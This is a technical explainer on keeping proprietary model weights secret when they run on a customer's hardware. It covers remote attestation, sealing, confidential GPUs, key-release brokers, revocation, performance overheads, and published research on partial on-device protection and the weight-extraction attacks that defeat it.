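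Passing the check shows that a machine is genuine and runs approved software, but not that the owner has licensed that machine. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wouldn't want every healthy laptop from a certain manufacturer on its network. If the hospital's licence covers two named servers, the owner's policy has to accept only the keys of those two processors. Otherwise the hospital could run the same virtual machine on any number of genuine Intel servers and pass the check on all of them.

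The owner also has to keep the reference values up to date. Any update to the executor, the kernel or the firmware changes a measurement, even if it only fixes a security flaw. The owner has to approve the new value before the hospital installs the update, or the model will fail its next attestation. The owner should eventually withdraw the old value, because otherwise the hospital could go back to the version with the flaw.

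### Sealing data to a measurement

Attestation shows someone at a distance what state a machine is in. Sealing uses that state locally, by encrypting data so that the machine can decrypt it only when it is in a particular state. Osborn and Challener describe how Microsoft's disk encryption, BitLocker, seals its key to the TPM's registers. If malware changes the bootloader, the registers have different values and the TPM doesn't release the key.

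The TPM has very little storage, so it keeps one main key on the chip and uses it to protect the others. It encrypts each new key together with a secret value held only by that TPM, and the computer stores the encrypted block on its disk. When software needs the key, the TPM decrypts the block and checks for the secret value to confirm that it created the block.

SGX seals data with a key that the processor recalculates each time from a secret in the chip and the enclave's measurement, so the key is never stored. The same enclave on the same chip always gets the same key. An altered enclave gets a different key, and so does a copy on another server, whereas white-box tables work on any machine.

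An executor could seal a decryption key after its first attestation and then restart without contacting the owner. That would suit a hospital with an unreliable connection, but the owner could no longer refuse a restart. Updating the executor changes its measurement, so the new version can't open the old version's data. SGX therefore also lets developers seal data to their own signing key, so that later versions of a program can read it.

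Sealing doesn't stop the hospital from restoring an old copy of the executor's scan count. The old file still decrypts because neither the chip nor the executor has changed. To detect this, the executor needs a counter outside the disk that nobody can turn back. TPMs have counters that only go up. But the TPM is usually a separate chip and the hospital controls the connection to it, so the executor would also need a secure way to read the counter.

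The owner could keep the count on its own server instead. Schambach and colleagues similarly use a central service to stop the hospital, or anyone else, from running duplicates. The service registers each confidential virtual machine under its own identity and marks it once it passes attestation, so a second copy can't claim to be the same machine.

### Adding the graphics processor

If the hardware protected only the main processor, the hospital could still read the weights on the GPU or on their way to it. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs therefore have a confidential mode, which extends a confidential virtual machine's protected area to one or more GPUs.

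Schambach and colleagues describe how the Hopper generation uses the signing key that NVIDIA builds into each chip. Each time the GPU starts, it creates a new attestation key and signs the public half with its permanent device key. A verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a report of its measurements signed with the attestation key. The verifier then does the following:

- It follows the certificates from the attestation key through the device key to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
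- It checks the signature on the report.
- It reads which driver and GPU firmware the report names, and downloads NVIDIA's lists of the correct measurements for those versions.
- It compares every measurement in the report with these lists, and accepts the GPU only if they all match.

The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on a shared key and use it to encrypt the data they exchange. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the weights and places them in shared memory. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them internally. Anyone who watches the shared memory or the connection sees only encrypted data.

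According to Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, the newer Blackwell generation encrypts several paths, including the data going to and from the GPU, the commands sent to it, and the links between GPUs. Encrypting the links matters because the largest models need several GPUs at once. NVIDIA supports this mode on up to eight GPUs together. The mode also turns off detailed profiling and some precise timers, which help programmers make software faster but could reveal protected data.

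Accounts differ on how the GPU's own memory is protected. Asad and Grunseid say the weights are encrypted there too, but all the encrypted paths they list run between chips. They measured speed and did not test whether any of the protections work. Schambach and colleagues say the memory is protected by isolation, meaning that the GPU blocks access from outside. An owner worried about physical attacks would need to find out which protection a given GPU model uses, because isolation doesn't hide the contents from someone who connects to the memory directly.

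The owner now needs two reports, one from the Intel or AMD processor and one from the NVIDIA GPU. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine like this a composite device, in which one part collects evidence from the others and passes everything to the verifier. Here the virtual machine collects the GPU's report. It could also check that report itself. The owner could rely on the result because the processor's report identifies the software that did the checking.

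The two reports must describe parts that are working together. Otherwise, a hospital with one genuine confidential GPU and one ordinary GPU could send the report from the first and the weights to the second. To prevent this, the virtual machine must check that the GPU that signed the report is the same one it shares an encryption key with. The owner must also trust NVIDIA as well as Intel, since a stolen NVIDIA key could undermine the protection even if Intel's processor worked perfectly.

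### What a valid report proves

Strictly, a valid quote proves that somebody with a key certified by the manufacturer signed a particular set of measurements after the verifier chose the nonce. The owner wants to conclude that the approved executor is running, unaltered and unobserved, on the hospital's server. That requires several assumptions:

- **Nobody else has the signing key.** Some manufacturers generate keys outside the chip and copy them in, so the key could leak from the factory as well as from the chip.
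- **The hardware and its firmware work as described.** Birkholz and colleagues note that roots of trust produce no evidence about themselves, so the verifier has only the manufacturer's word for them.
- **The verifier uses the right reference values.** An attacker who can edit the list of approved measurements doesn't need to break the hardware.
- **The approved software is sound.** A flaw that lets the hospital extract the weights is part of the executor the owner approved, so the measurement still matches.
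- **Nothing important has changed since the measurement.** NVIDIA describes attestation as something that normally happens once, at start-up. If an attacker takes over the executor an hour later through a flaw in its code, the earlier report is still valid.

The measurement taken at start-up usually covers the software but not the 140 GB of weights, which the executor loads afterwards and checks against the signed manifest. The owner can rely on this check because the hospital can no longer remove it without changing the executor's measurement.

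Attestation also doesn't show that the scan is genuine. Allen and colleagues point out that trusted computers in general can show that a program fetched data from a certain source, but not that the data are correct. If a technician uploads the wrong patient's scan, the approved model will produce a finding for the wrong patient, and every signature will still be valid.

Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes some attacks possible, so a verifier may choose to trust only devices on its own premises. A company can do this when it attests its own laptops or servers, but the owner of a locked model can't, because the purpose of the lock is to let the model run on hardware in someone else's building.

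## How is a model released only to approved hardware?

An attestation report protects a model only if the hospital needs something that the owner withholds until the report passes. Hanzlik, Zhang and colleagues designed a complete system on this principle, *MLCapsule*, in 2018 and published the final version in 2021. It runs the model offline in an SGX enclave on the customer's own computer, and aims to give the owner as much control as an online service would. Newer systems use the same principle, but withhold only a decryption key and allow the encrypted weights to be sent anywhere.

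### An early design: MLCapsule

MLCapsule needs a connection to the owner once, during setup:

1. The customer downloads the enclave's code and an ordinary program that manages the enclave.
2. The enclave uses remote attestation to show the owner that it is running the right code on a genuine processor. The owner can also ask the customer to log in, and check that the customer has paid.
3. The owner sends the weights to the enclave.
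4. The enclave seals the weights, and the managing program stores the encrypted result on disk.

After that the model works offline. The managing program gives the enclave an image to classify and loads the sealed weights one layer at a time, because the enclave has little memory. The enclave decrypts each layer, does the calculation and returns only the final answer. Customers can read the enclave's code to confirm that it doesn't send their data to the owner.

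The enclave counts queries and returns an error once the customer has used up the number paid for. A customer could start a new enclave with the count at zero, but it would have no weights, and the owner sets up each customer only once. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge that the customer could restore an old sealed copy of the count. To prevent this, they suggest using either a hardware counter or a group of other machines that store the latest value.

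The enclave can also look for suspicious queries, which helps against attackers who learn about the model from its answers. Hanzlik and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise a published attack that works out a model's design by sending it specially made images. In a test on handwritten digits, the classifier caught all 500 malicious images, accepted all 500 ordinary ones and added less than a millisecond of delay. However, the attack was not designed to avoid detection, and they expected later versions to be much harder to detect. They also found that an existing defence against people who train a copy of the model on its answers slowed the model down by a factor of 4 to 13.5, depending on the images.

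In tests on an ordinary desktop PC with two image-recognition networks, convolutional layers took about 1.2 times as long in the enclave as outside it. These layers apply a few weights many times across an image. Dense layers, which have far more weights and use each one once per image, took up to 25 times as long. One large dense layer took a second at first, because its weights and their encrypted copy didn't fit in the 90 MB available to the enclave. Decrypting the weights in small pieces reduced this to about a tenth of a second, compared with less than 5 milliseconds outside the enclave.

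These limits would have ruled out a modern language model, which consists largely of dense layers. A 140 GB model is more than 1,500 times the size of that enclave's memory. Hanzlik and colleagues also warned against using the SGX processors of the time, because other researchers had already found devastating attacks on them.

### Guarding the key instead of the weights

In current designs, the owner encrypts the weights once. The encrypted files can then be stored on a public download server or on the hospital's backup disks, because the owner only has to guard the key, which is usually 32 bytes long. A service called a key broker holds the key and sends it only to a machine whose attestation meets the owner's policy.

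A single leaked key opens every copy encrypted with it. An owner could use a different key for each customer, which would make a leaked key easier to trace, but any one of those keys would still unlock the same weights.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* applies this approach to proprietary models on customers' premises. The process goes as follows:

1. The owner builds and signs an image of a virtual machine that contains the executor. It also encrypts the weights and writes the policy for releasing the key.
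2. The owner uploads the key and the policy to a key-management service at the customer's site.
3. The operator configures the firmware, the host's operating system and the GPUs, then starts a confidential virtual machine from the owner's image.
4. A verifier sends a nonce. The virtual machine collects evidence about the processor, the GPUs and its own software, all tied to that nonce.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values and the policy.
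6. The key broker, which is part of the key-management service, confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided. It then sends the key into the virtual machine over an encrypted channel.
7. The executor decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting queries.

Other software can replace NVIDIA's components if it enforces an equivalent policy. Under NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, any such system must refuse to release the key if any part of the evidence doesn't match, and must never store the key where the host can read it. It must also log every attestation and key release without recording prompts, answers, weights or keys.

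Keeping the key-management service on site suits an air-gapped hospital, but it puts the key in a building where the owner's adversary may work. If the hospital's administrators can read the service's memory, they can take the key without attesting anything, so the service needs its own protection. Schambach and colleagues built a system that runs the service holding the secrets in a separate trusted execution environment. The party supplying the secrets attests that environment before supplying them. A model's owner could do the same before uploading a key.

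For customers who use Kubernetes, NVIDIA recommends Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs each group of packaged programs in its own small confidential virtual machine. Developers don't have to rewrite their programs. The virtual machine downloads and unpacks the encrypted software itself, so the host never has a readable copy, and an agent inside it asks the key broker for the key. The operating system inside is as small as possible, so that an attacker has fewer parts to attack. Schambach and colleagues warn that an administrator can use a Kubernetes command to enter a confidential virtual machine, so the operating system still has to block that command. Confidential Containers also doesn't protect network connections between programs, which need their own encryption.

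### A successful launch and a refused one

Suppose the hospital starts the scan-reading model on Monday from the owner's original image. On Tuesday, an administrator adds a remote login to the image, hoping to copy the weights out of memory once the model is running. The verifier then receives the following evidence (the image hashes are invented and shortened):

| Evidence | Approved value | Monday | Tuesday |
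|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The one just sent | Matches | Matches |
| Processor and firmware | Licensed server, current firmware | Matches | Matches |
| Virtual machine image | 7c41 | 7c41 | e09b |
| GPUs | Confidential mode on, approved firmware | Matches | Matches |
| Result | | Key released | Key refused |

On Monday, the broker sends the key, and the executor decrypts the weights, checks them against the signed manifest and begins reading scans. On Tuesday, the virtual machine starts normally, because nothing in this process stops the hospital from running its own software. But the broker doesn't send the key, so the 140 GB model stays encrypted.

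The signature stops the administrator from editing the report, and the nonce stops them from resending Monday's. If they restored the original image, the machine would get the key, but they couldn't log in because that image has no login.

Tuesday's launch would also have failed if the administrator had turned off confidential mode on the GPUs or installed unapproved firmware. NVIDIA says the verifier also rejects evidence that relies on revoked certificates, so a launch can fail even when the hospital has changed nothing.

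### The Weight Custody Manifest

An owner's policy needs a format that the key broker can read. In September 2026, OPAQUE proposed an open format called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which is still a developer preview. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

A WCM manifest identifies the weights and states where they may run. It lists the accepted measurements of the software that serves the model and the kinds of hardware evidence the key broker must receive, including evidence from a GPU if the policy requires it. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign the manifest. The manifest can also point to an OMS signature, which shows who published the weights.

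The broker must know in advance which manifest to enforce. Otherwise the hospital could write a manifest that accepts any software, sign it with its own keys and give it to the broker, and every signature would be valid. WCM also encrypts the model's key so that only the machine that produced the attestation report can decrypt it.

OPAQUE has published an example that anyone can run. When Siddique ran it, the broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for another, reporting that the second measurement was not on the accepted list. The example needs no special hardware, makes up its own attestation evidence, uses a placeholder key and contains no model weights. According to Help Net Security, the broker and the machine requesting the key run in one ordinary Python program.

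The example shows that the broker can compare a measurement with a list. It doesn't test whether the broker can recognise evidence from a genuine chip, which is the difficult part. The software also passes a set of 91 public tests, but the tests use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Siddique describes them as a self-test, not an independent certification.

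OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware: an NVIDIA H100 GPU and separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Outsiders can't confirm this by running the public example. Even if the runs went as reported, tests on cloud servers don't show how well the system would resist attack by a customer who has the machine in its own building. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software matched across 5,948 files. This makes it easier to confirm that a download corresponds to the source code, but does little to show whether the design is secure.

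### Taking the key back

Before the broker has released the key, the owner can revoke access simply by removing a customer, a processor or a software version from the policy. The broker then refuses the next request. Once the model is running, the key and the decrypted weights are in the memory of a machine in the hospital. The owner can't delete them remotely, so it has to rely on the executor to stop. Attestation gives the owner some reason to rely on the executor, because the hospital can't start an altered one and still receive the key.

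WCM makes permission expire unless the executor renews it at set intervals, because the hospital could block a message telling the executor to stop. If a renewal fails, the executor must stop answering queries and wipe the key, so a hospital that cut the connection could use the model only until the next renewal was due. With daily renewals, a hospital that reads 1,000 scans a day could read at most about 1,000 more after the owner revoked its permission. Hourly renewals would reduce this to about 40, but a network fault lasting more than an hour could stop the hospital from using the model.

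Renewal works only if the executor has a clock that the hospital can't slow down or set back. Siddique leaves finding one to whoever deploys WCM. He also warns that a program can record that it has wiped a key when the key is still in memory. The executor must erase the decrypted weights too, because once they are in the GPU's memory it can run the model without the key.

An owner could avoid relying on the clock by using a query limit, as MLCapsule does, and granting permission for 1,000 scans instead of one day. If the executor kept the count and the key only in protected memory, never on disk, the hospital would have no old copy of the count to restore. Every restart would erase both, so the executor would have to contact the key broker and attest again to get the key.

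An air-gapped hospital can renew permission only through a key service on its own site, and it could delay a revocation by refusing entry to whoever brings the new policy. The model's owner could limit the delay by giving the key service a permission that expires, which again requires a clock or a counter.

Revocation also can't undo a leak. If someone has copied the decrypted weights, stopping the executor doesn't affect the copy. If someone has stolen only the key, they can still use it to decrypt any encrypted copy they have kept. Changing the key protects later versions of the model, but not versions encrypted with the old key.

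### How much slower is a protected model?

The two most detailed sets of measurements come from researchers outside the chip makers, although both teams include people at companies that work on confidential computing. Schambach and colleagues, from the Technical University of Dresden and two companies, tested one H200 GPU. Asad and Grunseid ran each workload with and without protection on the same server, which had eight newer B200 GPUs.

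| Test | Hardware | Model and setting | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, one request at a time | 62.8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | The same model, 64 requests at once | 35.0% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, standard software | About 35 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters, adapted software | About 1.5% |
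| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same model and software | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of runs |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training models of about 40 billion parameters | 10 to 13% |

The overheads for running a model are measured in throughput, the amount of text it produces per second. Schambach and colleagues used prompts and answers of 128 tokens each. The check of the AI application that they added to the normal protection did not measurably affect speed.

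Asad and Grunseid found that protection hardly affects the GPU's calculations but slows its communication with the processor. Each command that gives the GPU work takes 15.7 microseconds when encrypted, instead of 3.45. In an artificial test that imitated a language model, each step needed about 181 such commands, and protection made the step take 2.41 times as long. When the researchers recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as a single unit, the step took only 1.04 times as long. Multiplying the extra time per command by 181 accounts for about 60% of the delay when the commands were sent separately, so other delays, such as copying results back from the GPU, must also have contributed.

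This probably helps explain the large overhead on the H200. A small model finishes each step quickly, so a fixed delay takes up more of the total time. Handling 64 requests together spreads that delay across all of them. The overhead also depends on software. Asad and Grunseid say that the overhead on their single-GPU workload fell from more than 35% to less than 1% after they changed how the software sends work to the GPU.

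Using several GPUs adds overhead because the data they send each other is encrypted. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight on the 229-billion-parameter model, with less overhead, so a customer may do better with fewer. Overhead is lowest when the model writes long answers, and can reach 30 to 40% when it reads long prompts and writes short answers. A hospital that asks for a brief finding on a long patient record might therefore see a larger slowdown than the best results show.

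NVIDIA also measured a low single-digit percentage overhead on Blackwell GPUs in its own tests, according to Asad and Grunseid. An overhead that small is not a strong reason to reject protection. If throughput fell by 35%, however, the hospital would need about 50% more GPUs to do the same work.

These percentages exclude the time needed to start and attest a confidential virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to a single GPU at about 10 GB per second, so loading a 140 GB model over one connection would take at least 14 seconds, which is still short compared with the minutes needed to hash the files.

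Confidential computing can protect a model spread across eight GPUs, as the tests with encrypted links show. Older accounts often limit it to one GPU, which is out of date. Each B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, so a protected server with eight of them has nearly 1.5 TB. A model that needs more must be split across several servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that arrangement, but they expect it to be harder to protect efficiently.

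### Who offers this

Google and Anthropic both let customers run closed models on their own premises, Anthropic through AWS. But leading developers' recent privacy announcements have mostly been about the customer's data, not the weights. In November 2026, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that business customers could keep records of their prompts and answers in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. OpenAI was testing a system that would hide prompts even from OpenAI while its models processed them, but neither arrangement puts the weights on the customer's hardware.

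Anthropic still requires customers of its most capable models to keep these records for 30 days so that its software can scan them for signs of cyberattacks. If it finds any, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but Anthropic can't read the conversation. A hospital with a sealed container might accept similar monitoring if it could confirm what the program sends to the model's owner.

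*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records any disclosure of a user's data before the data leaves the protected machine. The user can read this log, which gives the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. A key broker in a second protected machine releases the key to saved conversations only to software with the right measurement. On a server with an H100 GPU, the logging made an AI agent's tasks take 0.44% longer. The log doesn't block a disclosure, so a user may find out about a leak only after it has happened.

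Companies that rent out computing power have been more explicit about protecting weights. In March 2026, Corvex (2026) announced early access to a service in which the model's builder holds the key and releases it only after attestation. Corvex says the weights are then readable only inside the GPU's protected memory. It overstates this protection by calling it "a certainty", because the builder still has to trust the chip makers and its own approved software. CoreWeave announced a similar framework in October, in which a customer's key-management system can require attestation before it releases a secret. CoreWeave plans to extend hardware protection across processors, GPUs and the links between them, starting with selected machines. The Corvex and CoreWeave systems are mainly meant to protect a model from the company that rents out the machine, which has less reason to steal it than a customer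 who wants to avoid paying for a licence.

Anthropic may be preparing to do more in this area. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* that the company acquired OPAQUE in October 2026. In *Romanian co-founded tech company Opaque acquired by Anthropic*, Dumitrescu quotes a statement in which OPAQUE lists WCM among the open projects it has developed with a wider community. The statement mentions no plan to release Claude's weights to customers under WCM.

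## What if the model does not fit inside the protected hardware?

A data-centre server can protect a 140 GB model because its GPUs have a confidential mode. Phones, tablets and small medical devices usually have much less protected memory, and the GPU or neural processing unit (NPU) that does most of their arithmetic is often outside the protected area. If the hospital's doctors want a language model on their tablets to summarise notes at the bedside, the model's owner has to decide what to do with the weights that don't fit in protected memory.

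A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 GB at two bytes per weight, or 1.5 GB when quantized to four bits. The Intel SGX enclaves that Schlögl and Böhme (2020) used in *eNNclave* had 128 MB of reserved memory, of which a program could use about 120 MB. Even the four-bit model is more than 12 times that size.

An enclave can swap weights in and out, but a language model needs nearly all of its weights for every token it generates. SGX takes roughly 40,000 processor cycles to swap one 4 kB page of memory. Swapping 1.5 GB would take about 15 billion cycles, or 5 seconds per token on a 3 GHz processor, before any arithmetic. The arithmetic would also be slow, since Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, put a GPU at 50 or more times the speed of an SGX enclave.

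### Keeping only the last layers inside

Schlögl and Böhme's eNNclave protects only the part of the model that the owner needs to keep secret. Developers often build a specialised network by retraining a public one on their own data. In image networks, the early layers pick out general features and the last layers use them to make the specific decision. With eNNclave, the owner leaves the public early layers unchanged and trains only the last ones. The early layers then run unprotected on the GPU, and the last ones run in the enclave.

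Anyone can read the early layers, but they reveal nothing about the owner's data because the owner's training never changed them. The secret weights stay on disk, sealed to the processor and the enclave's code. After setup, the device needs no connection to the owner.

The owner cannot improve the early layers, which can make the model less accurate. Schlögl and Böhme report accuracy close to that of a fully retrained model, but Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, say that the method reduces accuracy significantly. An owner would therefore have to test it on their own task. The method also suits image classifiers better than language models, because fine-tuning a language model usually changes weights in every layer.

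### Borrowing an untrusted chip

In Slalom, the enclave controls the whole calculation but sends the heaviest part, the linear layers, to an untrusted GPU. These layers multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. In VGG16, an image network that Tramèr and Boneh tested, all other operations made up only about 1.5% of the work. The enclave disguises each input before sending it to the GPU.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The first output is 2 times the first input plus 3 times the second, and the second output is the first input plus 4 times the second. An input of (5, 2) should therefore give (16, 13). The enclave gets this answer without showing the GPU the input:

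1. In advance, the enclave picks a random mask, (7, 4), and runs the layer on it, which gives (26, 23).
2. When the input arrives, the enclave adds the mask and sends the GPU (12, 6).
3. The GPU runs the layer and returns (42, 36).
4. The enclave subtracts (26, 23) and gets (16, 13).

This works because *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*) for a linear layer *f*. The enclave uses each mask only once, and the real system works with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so the masked input the GPU receives looks random.

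The enclave must also check that the GPU did the work correctly. It keeps two secret multipliers for the outputs, say 3 and 5. Combining these with the weights in advance gives two multipliers for the inputs, 11 and 29. For a correct answer, both sets give the same total:

3 × 16 + 5 × 13 = 113 and 11 × 5 + 29 × 2 = 113

If the GPU had returned 43 instead of 42, the first total would have been 116. A wrong answer passes only if it happens to fit multipliers that the GPU never receives. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the check takes about 8,000 multiplications, while repeating the calculation would take nearly 17 million.

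With masking and checking, Slalom ran 4 to 11 times faster than the enclave alone, and with checking only, 6 to 20 times faster. The masking figures exclude preparation, when the enclave itself has to run every linear layer on the masks. Slalom therefore does this work in quiet periods, which helps if queries arrive in bursts.

Slalom doesn't protect the owner's weights, because the GPU needs to read them. Tramèr and Boneh designed it for a server that already has the model, where the secret is the customer's input. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that masking the weights the way Slalom masks inputs, by adding a random number to each one, wouldn't reduce the enclave's work. To remove the mask, the enclave would have to multiply each new input by all the random numbers, which is as much work as running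 the layer. Designers have therefore used simpler disguises that an enclave can remove with little computation.

### What partial protection gave away

By 2023 researchers had published many ways to split a model between protected and unprotected hardware. The designers mostly assumed that the exposed part would reveal little more to an attacker than the model's answers do. To test this assumption, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 designs, sorted ten of them into five types, and attacked one of each type.

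The attacker in these tests controls everything on the device outside the protected area and can find a public model with the same structure. The attacker combines the public model with the exposed weights, then trains the combined model on the protected model's answers to queries, using fewer than 1% as many queries as there were original training examples. Zhang and colleagues compared the stolen copy with one made by an attacker who saw only the answers, in 12 cases covering three image networks and four sets of pictures.

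| Design | What stays inside | Accuracy of the stolen copy, relative to full protection |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection | The whole model | 1.00 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights, and some simple steps | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | The non-linear steps; the other layers are outside in disguise | 4.28 |
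| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 |

In one case, a network called ResNet18 sorted pictures into 100 categories. The stolen copy was right 15% of the time under full protection, 70 to 79% under the five designs, and 82% with no protection. ShadowNet did worst on average even though it disguised every layer it exposed, because the attacker could recover 95% of the disguised weights.

Partial protection also leaked information about the training data. An attacker could tell more reliably whether a particular picture had been used in training, which for a medical model could reveal that someone had been a patient.

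Putting more of the model inside helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no reliable way to predict how much is enough. They tested shielding different numbers of the last layers of a network called AlexNet, using four sets of pictures. On two sets, only shielding the whole network matched full protection. On the other two, shielding 39% of the computation was enough. An owner would have to repeat the experiment for every model and task.

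Zhang and colleagues blame the practice of training the model first and splitting it afterwards, when the private data have already influenced every layer. Their design, TEESlice, splits the model before training. It leaves a public network unchanged, adds small private pieces and trains only those, then removes as many pieces as it can without losing accuracy. All the private pieces run inside the protected area, so TEESlice, like eNNclave, exposes only weights that were already public. Stolen copies of TEESlice models scored 1.23 on the scale in the table, and the protected area did less than a tenth of the computation that the other designs needed for similar security.

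### Disguised weights in language models

Newer designs for language models mostly follow ShadowNet's approach. The protected area does the light work and gives the GPU disguised weights for the heavy multiplication. Zhou and colleagues show that seven published designs use only four basic disguises on a layer's table of weights. They reorder the columns, multiply each column by a secret number, change a small fraction of the entries, or add a pattern with a simple structure. If *W* is the original table, every combination of these fits one formula:

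disguised weights = (*W* + *S* + *L*) *D* Π

*S* contains the few changed entries, *L* is the simple pattern, *D* scales the columns and Π reorders them. An enclave can undo all four with little computation, but none hides a column very well.

A public base model makes the weakness much worse. Suppose a column in the public model is (3, 4), and the owner's fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 3.9). The enclave doubles it to (6.2, 7.8) and moves it elsewhere in the table. The column still points in almost the same direction as (3, 4), so someone with the public model can recognise it and estimate how much the enclave stretched it. Real columns have hundreds of entries or more, so an accidental match is unlikely.

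*MirageNet* (2026), a design that also combines a protected area with a GPU, takes account of the same problem. It notes that private weights are often similar enough to public ones for an attacker to find the disguised weights and restore them with simple calculations. Disguising only some weights can even make them easier to spot, because they no longer fit the smooth curve that a network's weights normally form when sorted by size.

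Zhou and colleagues tested five of the published designs, and the general formula, on four models, the largest of which was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their attacker owns the device, records the disguised weights that reach the GPU, has the public base model and can collect a few of the protected model's answers. On average, copies built from answers alone were right 62.5% of the time, and copies built with full access to the undisguised weights were right 91.1% of the time. Copies built using the disguised weights were right 90.0% to 90.6% of the time, so the disguises gave almost no protection.

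Some of the designs regularly change how they disguise the weights so that an attacker can't gradually learn a fixed disguise. This didn't help, because the attack compares several disguised versions of the same weights.

Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes several columns together, and several rows. The copies' average score fell to 62.2%, about the same as for copies made from answers alone. But they tested the disguise only against their original attack, not one adapted to it, and they don't claim it is secure in general. In one of the nine cases they report, the copy was still 31% more accurate than one made from answers alone.

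All these tests used models that were built from public ones and did short classification tasks. If an owner trained a model from scratch and never released a version of it, attackers would have no public model to compare it with. The disguises would still leak information. For example, a design that changes 1% of the entries leaves the other 99% readable. Owners are safest treating any weights they send to an unprotected chip as published.

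### Protecting the accelerator as well

The owner can avoid splitting the model if the accelerator has its own protection. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs work with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does not require trusting the main processor. The team, at Huawei's research centre in Zurich, built it on a Huawei NPU by changing the firmware and software but not the hardware.

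The computer that contains the NPU receives only encrypted weights and data. Before decrypting them, the NPU blocks the computer's access to the memory that will hold them. The NPU also checks the list of operations it is about to carry out, since a dishonest operator could otherwise add a command to copy the weights out. It encrypts the results before restoring the computer's access to that memory.

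The protection made a language model with 125 million parameters 0.91% slower and one with 8 billion parameters 0.028% slower. Dhar and colleagues did not consider side channels. Their NPU is a data-centre card with 32 GB of memory, which would easily hold a 3-billion-parameter model, but the card is too large for a tablet.

In phones and tablets, the accelerator is usually part of the main chip and shares its memory. Dhar and colleagues list several research designs for such chips, including StrongBox, which uses TrustZone and a trusted monitor to protect a built-in GPU. They object that some of these designs leave decisions about memory to a highly privileged monitor, which enlarges the trusted computing base. The model's owner would also need the manufacturer's cooperation to add this protection to a tablet the hospital has already bought.

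### An encrypted model inside TrustZone

A small enough model can run without the accelerator. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) run a whole model on the main processor in TrustZone's secure world. Their design comes close to a complete sealed container for a small device.

One approach is to compile the model and the code that runs it into a single WebAssembly program. The secure world's operating system can't run ordinary Linux programs, so a developer would normally have to rewrite a program for it. But WebAssembly needs only a runtime, which translates its instructions for the processor. The owner can therefore replace the model without rewriting the runtime, which serves as part of the executor.

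The owner first prepares the device, in what Vandenberghe and colleagues call the provisioning phase. The owner creates a pair of signing keys and puts the public key in the secure world's operating system. The owner then signs that system with the device's secure-boot key, so that the device will not boot an altered version, and installs the system and the executor. Finally, the owner creates a secret key and burns it into fuses in the chip, which nobody can rewrite and only the secure world can read.

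The device can then run the model without an internet connection:

1. An ordinary program copies the encrypted model into memory that both worlds can use.
2. The executor in the secure world verifies the owner's signature.
3. It derives the decryption key from the secret in the fuses and decrypts the model.
4. The runtime runs the model and returns the answer to the ordinary program.

An administrator of the device's normal operating system can copy the encrypted file but can't decrypt it or install a different executor. This protection depends on the model's owner controlling the device during provisioning, so it wouldn't work for a tablet that the hospital had bought and set up itself. Vandenberghe and colleagues also exclude side channels and attacks that require physical access to the chip, although a dishonest hospital would have such access.

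They measured the slowdown on an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for robots and similar devices. The image network MobileNetV2 took 5.6% longer in the secure world than outside it, but both versions used WebAssembly. An ordinary Linux version took about half as long as either, so moving the model from ordinary Linux to the secure world would make it take about twice as long. In a set of standard calculations, WebAssembly was 22% slower than a program written specially for the secure world. These measurements exclude the time to verify and decrypt the file, and decryption time grew in proportion to the file's size.

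The practical obstacles are more serious for a language model:

- The secure world can't use the GPU or run several threads at once.
- The tool that converts models supports only about half of the standard operations.
- The amount of available memory varies between devices, and a large model can take memory that other secure programs need.
- The secure world's operating system couldn't load a 14.9 MiB version of MobileNetV2 that didn't use WebAssembly.

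A four-bit language model with 3 billion parameters is about 100 times the size of MobileNetV2. For now, the design suits a small image-recognition model, such as one in a portable scanner, better than a language-model assistant on a doctor's tablet.

### Licences tied to one device

The fuse key can also tie a licence to a device. If the owner burns a different key into each tablet, a file encrypted for one tablet is useless on another. eNNclave gets a similar result because its key depends on the processor. But without a connection, the owner can't block later runs, and nobody can change the fuses to end a licence early.

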